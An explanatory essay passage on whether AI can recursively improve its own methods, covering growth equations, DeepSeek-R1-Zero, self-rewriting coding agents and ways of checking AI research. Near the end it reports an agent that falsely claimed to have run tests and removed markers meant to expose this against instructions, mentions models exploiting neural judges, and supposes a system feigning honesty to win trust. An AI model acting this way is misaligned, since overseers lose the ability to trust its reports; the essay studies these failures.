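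The chip figures are harder to explain away, but they don't show that self-improvement would run down. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. So each doubling of effort bought about five doublings of density. If the researchers had run on those chips, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the extra thinking would have far exceeded the extra difficulty. Ideas can get harder to find and progress can still speed up, provided that each idea adds enough to the ability to find more. (A new chip factory would still have taken years to build.)

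### The exponent that decides

Economists often combine the two effects in one equation. If A is the current level of a technology, the rate at which it improves is

rate of improvement = c × Aᵖ

where c is a constant and p says how much the current level helps. Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year. The table shows how many years it would take to reach higher levels.

| Exponent p | To reach 2 | To reach 4 | To reach 8 | To reach 16 |
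|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 | 60 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 27.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.4 |

With p = ½, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 6.9 years. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A would pass every finite level within ten years.

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed a fuller version in 1995:

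rate of improvement = c × Lˡ × A¹⁻ᵇ

L is the number of researchers. The exponent l is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and b is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly. The exponent on A is 1 − b, which is below 1, so growth slows if the number of researchers stays the same. That agrees with Bloom's finding that the chip industry had to keep hiring.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently they use that hardware. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles as well. The exponent on A becomes 1 + l − b, which is above 1 whenever l is greater than b, that is, whenever r = l/b is above 1.

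### Two AI laboratories

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines the same ratio, r, in more practical terms, as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles. In its example, an imaginary laboratory starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

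The table compares two versions of the laboratory. In the first, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, so r is about 0.63. In the second, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many, so r is about 1.7.

| AI researchers | Papers needed, r ≈ 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, r ≈ 1.7 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
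| 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both laboratories. In the first, the difficulty triples while the workforce doubles, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times, starting at two months, form a series like the compiler's and add up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so on paper the laboratory makes infinite progress in that time.

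Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would be about 32 times as efficient after ten months, even though each doubling took longer than the last. The slowdown might do little to help people who had to respond to such a change.

### The time round the loop

No laboratory will make infinite progress, and one reason, according to Forethought's 2026 analysis of growth equations, is that each round of improvement takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder in steps, because it has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up again. If the two are thirty metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. AI systems would also improve in steps, and a step might last months if it involves training a new model.

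An equation like Jones's leaves these steps out. It assumes every tiny gain is instantly available for the next, which is how it can reach infinity. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by any particular date. For that, the length of the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

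The author suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it eventually levels off near some limit. The author considers a runaway in the strict mathematical sense unlikely, but warns that even doing AI research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

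Short-term measurements can't show whether a system's gains will compound or run down. A feedback loop that looks too weak to sustain itself might strengthen later, and one that looks explosive might be about to reach the point where each round of improvement can't get any shorter.

### How strong the loop is now

People can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown. Most of the estimates Forethought used in 2025 came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures count only gains in efficiency, not new abilities, so Forethought's overall guess was higher, between 1 and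 4.

It then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in the past had more computing power each year to test their ideas. With a fixed stock of computers, they might find fewer good ideas. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from test runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

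Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that the data are too weak to say whether r is above or below 1. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers and got central estimates above 1 for language models, image recognition and programs that learn by trial and error. But research on one kind of AI often helps another. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to work on image recognition, and counting only the papers about language leaves that work out.

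Another estimate used OpenAI's spending on computing, which grew about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff numbers, which grew about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, that effort rose roughly 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency tripled each year, so r was a little under 1. If AI replaced the staff but the supply of computers stayed fixed, it would increase only the staff's third of the effort. All the estimates of r would then fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

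Much of the disagreement, then, is about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computers. Ho and Whitfill want to test this with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover. They also doubt that Jones's equation holds for millions of AI researchers, since it sets no limit on how many can usefully work at once. With enough researchers, the equation would predict almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study which research tasks AI still can't do, and why.

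A more recent paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), examines whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computers. It measures AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimates from past data that doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. It also estimates that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so keeping up the pace after each doubling of efficiency takes about twice the effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would therefore have to make research about twice as productive, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

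The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. They probably overestimated the gain, which would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but that the effect is growing and could cross the threshold soon. In a note about their paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A result below the threshold today is also consistent with an r above 1, because r describes what would happen once AI did all the research, and people still do much of it.

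The loop could also speed up and then stall. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using half the computing, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units of computing to 50.5, so the whole process is not quite twice as efficient. Further work on the faster stage would then save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, which could lead to spurts of progress that end when the harder tasks limit further gains.

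The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects this general kind of friction to slow the loop. According to Whitfill and Cunningham, he reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth.

### From software to methods

All these estimates concern the efficiency of AI software, which can rise without any improvement in reasoning. A system is more efficient when it gets the same score with less computing, and faster code or cleaner training data can achieve that without changing how the system tests its beliefs. Some of the gains might come from better methods of reasoning, but none of the estimates separates those out.

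To estimate r for methods, someone would have to count methods, measure the effort that went into finding them, and work out how much each one helped with the next. The history of medicine suggests some feedback. Randomised trials gave researchers something reliable enough to be worth auditing, and the audits exposed further faults. But that loop took about half a century, partly because people had to use a method for years before they could see what was wrong with it.

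A superhuman mind could greatly shorten each round of improvement for methods it can test on problems with known answers, since it might run millions of such tests in a day. It would have much less of an advantage with a method for choosing drugs against ageing, for example, because each round might have to wait for the results of a long trial.

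## What AI systems have done towards finding their own methods

Some AI systems already improve by making millions of attempts at problems with known answers. Whether any of them has found a better method depends on what improved.

Suppose a system's job is to factor large numbers. If it factors a number that nobody had been able to factor, it has found an answer. If it writes a program that searches for factors ten times faster, it has improved a tool. If it starts multiplying its factors back together before reporting them, it has improved its method, because it now has a better way of deciding which answers to accept.

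Step 5 of the argument predicts better methods of reasoning, so only changes of method are direct evidence for it. Most news about AI in science is about answers to scientific questions. A system could produce any number of these, and build itself excellent tools, while still testing its beliefs just as people do.

### Checking that nobody rewarded

The best-known change of method comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A language model starts as a "base model", which has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually train it on worked solutions written by people. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, suspected that human examples might hold a model back, so they trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. *Nature* published the work in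 September 2025.

The model attempted each question in mathematics, programming or logic 16 times. A simple program compared its final answers with the correct ones, or ran its code against a set of tests. Regardless of how it had reasoned, the model got one reward for being right and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

Training compared each attempt with the other 15. Leaving out the reward for format, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the push towards or away from an attempt is

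(its score − the average score) / the standard deviation of the scores

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and its most common answer was scored. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average for human competitors. The model's solutions grew from hundreds of words to thousands, and it used more and more of that text to check results, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the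 word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered something.

This fits the definition of a better method. Nobody told the model to check its work, but attempts that included checking were more often right, so training made checking more common. However, a fixed training procedure selected this change, not the model, much as one selected AlphaGo Zero's moves. The engineers also helped by doubling the maximum length of a solution about four-fifths of the way through training, at which point accuracy jumped.

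R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. For the public version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. This loss suggests that a method shaped only by its results may not be one people can follow.

### An argument inside one model

Reasoning models like DeepSeek's often write as if several people were arguing. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this is why the models reason well. Two of the team also wrote the paper claiming that every leap in intelligence came from a new social unit.

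Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to the public version of DeepSeek-R1 and to an ordinary model built on the same base. Another AI model then read the solutions and looked for signs of conversation. The share of solutions in which the model asked itself a question and answered it was about 35 percentage points higher for R1, and the share in which it switched to another point of view was about 21 points higher. The researchers adjusted for R1's longer solutions.

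That comparison can't show that the arguing helps, so Kim and colleagues also altered a model's internal activity while it was thinking. Researchers can identify patterns in this activity that occur with recognisable features of the text. One such pattern occurs with words like "Oh!" when someone in a conversation is surprised. The team strengthened it in a small model that had learned from R1's solutions, and had the model play Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32, because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

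Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy over 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening other patterns picked at random helped much less, although those linked to conversation did about four points better than the rest.

So the surprise pattern does affect reasoning, at least on this puzzle, but it is less certain that a society of voices explains the effect. Strengthening the pattern also made the model compare its result with the target nearly six more times per puzzle, a bigger change than in any conversational habit. Surprise may simply make a model recheck what it has just written. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for only a minor part of the gain, but this estimate depends on another AI model's count of the habits.

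They also trained a small base model on Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more often. In another test, they first gave some copies of the model solutions written as conversations, and gave other copies solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. Early in the training that followed, the first group was right 38% of the time and the second 28%. With a model from a different family, the gap later widened to 40% against 18%.

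These results bear on the claim that only societies improve their methods, because one model seems able to get some of the benefit of criticism by criticizing itself. But all the voices come from the same weights, so they probably share mistakes, as identical copies would. Arguing both sides of a question is also a very old human method, and the results came from small models on tasks that were easy to score.

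### Whether the methods were already there

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that reinforcement learning adds anything new. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

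For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training then raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its success rate on B to zero.

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single try, but there is now a problem that it can never solve.

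The real differences were smaller. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model given 128 tries solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single try from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems the model could solve within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models better at picking out lines of reasoning they could already produce.

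The arithmetic of training explains why. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes a success is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 1.6%

The other 98.4% of the time, the model learns nothing from that problem. It can only strengthen what it already does occasionally by chance. But this doesn't set a permanent limit, because practice on easier problems might help the model solve harder ones more often.

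Yue and colleagues did find one kind of training, distillation, that widened the range of problems a model could solve. Distillation trains a small model on the solutions of a stronger one, so it depends on a superior reasoner, which bootstrapping is supposed to do without.

The researchers tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), while R1-Zero has 671 billion. They limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time. The direct evidence for their claim that the trained models' reasoning already lay within the base models' range is also thin, because their most direct test used 16 solutions to each of two problems.

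Others soon disputed the conclusion. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, on a wider mix of tasks, and reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it solved some problems its starting model never solved, however many attempts it made. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out the same year that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. When they counted only correct answers reached by sound reasoning, the trained models still did better than their starting models. Yue and colleagues had checked only a few dozen of the hardest problems by hand, and had found at least one sound solution to most of them. The dispute has continued into 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

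Even if Yue and colleagues are right, counting a problem as solved when any of 256 attempts succeeds is too generous to the base model, because somebody with the answer key has to pick out the correct attempt. A researcher with 256 conflicting answers and no key is hardly better off than before. Using a good method every time is a real improvement on using it occasionally. Balfour allocated belladonna fairly in 1854, but medicine gained little from the idea until doctors used it routinely. R1-Zero's training therefore did improve its method, though it is still unclear whether the model found anything that was not already in its pretraining text.

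### How much came from human text

DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this data included many examples of people reasoning. It also included answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted online, though DeepSeek says it did not add any deliberately. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the base model produced "aha moments" before any reinforcement learning.

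Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained two small base models, Qwen and Llama, in the same way on the number game Countdown. Qwen improved much more. Even before the training, it had sometimes checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely had. When the researchers showed Llama examples of these habits before this training, it improved about as much as Qwen. The examples worked even if their answers were wrong, so Llama had lacked the habits rather than the solutions.

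Checking and backtracking therefore look like methods that the models picked up from human writing and then learned to use more often. This doesn't count heavily against the argument, since scientists also get most of their methods from other people. But it means R1-Zero is only weak evidence that machines can find methods people don't have. A much stronger test would be to train a model only on text from before 1900 and see whether it came up with random assignment. That would be difficult, because much less text survives from then and later writing could easily get into the training data.

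### A learning rule that no person wrote

Another line of research relies far less on human text. AlphaGo Zero learned by a fixed procedure that its designers had written. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a machine search for such a procedure.

A learning rule determines how a program changes after each experience. Suppose a program has to learn a number, which is 10. It starts by guessing 0, and after each try it closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If the fraction is 0.1, its error after two tries is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. At 0.11 the error would be 7.92, so a slightly larger fraction is better. A second program could learn a better learning rule for the first by making that comparison, raising the fraction a little and repeating.

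Oh and colleagues did this with a neural network in place of the single fraction. At first the network was random, so the programs that followed its instructions changed themselves at random. The researchers had hundreds of these programs play video games, measured how well they learned, calculated which small changes to the network would have made them learn better, and made those changes. After many rounds, the network had become a good learning rule.

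The researchers also left room for the rule to develop its own concepts. Designers usually specify what a game-playing program predicts, such as how many points a move will bring. These programs also made predictions that had no meaning at first, and the rule determined how to use them. Some came to signal that a large reward was near, or how uncertain the program's choice of move would soon be.

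Oh and colleagues developed the first version of the rule on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train programs on two other collections of games. Adding those collections to the search produced a stronger rule. They then tested both versions on three more games that had not been used to develop either. The rules matched or beat the best human-designed ones on several hard tests, including games that looked and worked quite differently from those in the search.

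This learning rule is probably the best evidence so far that a machine can find a method for itself that improves on what experts had designed. A learning rule is a procedure for revising what a program expects and does based on experience. This one came from the programs' own play in a set of games, and it is also useful outside those games.

The search was narrow. People designed the space of possible rules, which left out radically different ideas of learning. The search also moved in small steps that each had to help, so it could not try a strange idea that would help only later. The researchers' own procedure did all the searching and stayed the same throughout, and the new rule was not used to look for a better one. Like Go, the games also gave quick and definite results.

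### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that improves itself. The name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so Zhang and colleagues' system changes its code first and then tests whether the change helped.

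The system started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software, with only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent read the records of its own failures on a set of programming tasks, proposed a new feature for itself, and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the modified agent on the tasks. If the agent could still edit code, the system added it to an archive, from which it chose the next agents to modify. Better agents were more likely to be chosen, but even poor ones had some chance, because a change that doesn't help now may make a later improvement possible.

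After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a well-known test, up from 20%. On a second test, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification, so improved agents never got to modify others. This version did worse. That is some evidence of recursive self-improvement, though it doesn't show whether the gains would have continued or tapered off.

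Most of the improvements were to tools, such as better ways to edit files and handle long documents. At least one was closer to a method, a step in which the agent reviewed proposed solutions before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues call it peer review, and it is again something people already do.

The agents could rewrite the code around the language model, but not the model itself, the archive, or the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. Eurisko could edit more of itself, but it had far less knowledge.

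Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that does better on programming tasks is also better at modifying itself. That is reasonable, since modifying itself is a programming task, but a good programmer isn't always good at designing better programmers. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor to their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, makes itself new tools while working on a task.

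*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports that this has brought gains in more than one field. These are the closest anyone has come to building the system the argument describes, one that uses its methods to improve its methods. They still depend on people to decide what counts as an improvement.

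### Research with and without supervision

Research involves choosing questions, designing experiments and judging results, so new methods would be especially valuable there. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model produced a similar outcome.

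Two cases are too few to show much about how often agents would fail, and later models may do better. But they show that an agent can write and run all the code for a project and still not produce research that the people who know the question best will accept.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work with a high level of independence while people still supervise. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work, so the figure partly depends on Claude's assessment of itself. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

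The figure shows who does the work but little about how they do it. A new head of a laboratory might lead every project and run them all exactly as the previous head did. If Claude had brought better methods, one would expect more reliable results, or the same results from fewer experiments, and a count of projects can't show either.

### When the scorer is wrong

A system that looks for better methods will keep whatever scores well, as Eurisko did, even if it doesn't lead to the truth.

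Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where several of the Darwin Gödel Machine's makers worked, reported in 2025 that the system's agent sometimes claimed to have tested its code when it hadn't. The agent wrote a false record of the tests, then later read it and took it as proof that the code worked. The researchers added markers to the agent's output that would expose false records, and rewarded the agent for not producing them. In some runs the agent got a better score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to. The researchers noticed because they had kept a log of every change.

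Scores can also be misleading when no one has tampered with the scorer. Suppose 80 agents would each solve 40% of tasks in the long run, and each takes a test of 200 tasks. Luck alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 scores will typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the top-scoring agent will appear to solve about 48% of tasks, although it is no better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues' gain of 30 points is too large for luck to explain, but a system that looked for small gains in this way could collect many useless changes. Testing on new tasks would expose them, just as a second trial exposes a drug that did well by chance.

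The scorer may also reward right answers that come from wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked answers to the hardest problems by hand and found a few that no sound reasoning supported. A model that guesses well gets the same reward as one that reasons well, so training may favour guessing if it is easier. This matters little while the system faces only the kind of problem it trained on, but the guesses will fail on a new kind.

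To avoid this danger, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with only simple, fixed checks. It did not let another neural network judge the reasoning, because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit such judges. The public version needed a judge for qualities like helpfulness, which no simple rule can measure. The researchers used it for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with more steps the model began to get higher scores from the judge without getting better. Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people wherever a reliable check exists, and consider tasks without one an unsolved problem.

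Good judgement about open scientific questions is hard to check. Nobody has an answer key for the causes of ageing, and experts often disagree about which of two theories has more support. A system trained to satisfy expert reviewers may find better ways of investigating or just learn what reviewers like, and either could look like better science for years.

### Proofs and predictions

Mathematics has a partial solution to the problem of trusting methods that nobody understands, because a computer can check a detailed proof. Lean, a program that does this, needs the proof in a special formal language. People could rely on every proof that passed, however a machine had found it.

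In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many, but not all, included proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. To check a formally proved result, a mathematician needs to confirm only that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, which is usually far less work than checking the argument. Specialists have to follow the reasoning behind the other results, and with so many manuscripts published at once, that could take them a very long time.

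A formal proof shows that an answer is correct, though, not that the method used to find it is reliable. Proving a hundred theorems would be good evidence that a machine's way of finding proofs works, but it wouldn't show whether the same way of thinking would be reliable in biology, where no program can check the conclusions.

The nearest thing to Lean there is a prediction recorded before the result is known. To test whether a system has a better method for deciding which drugs will work, researchers could have it record a probability of success for each of a hundred trials before they report, and have people using ordinary methods do the same. Scoring both sets of predictions by squared error, as the Good Judgment Project did, would show which was better, even if nobody understood how the system arrived at its numbers. The system could not have read the results in advance or altered them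 afterwards.

Such a test is only as fast as its trials. It also assumes that the system is trying to do well every time. A system could make a hundred honest predictions to gain people's trust, then make a dishonest one in a case that mattered more.
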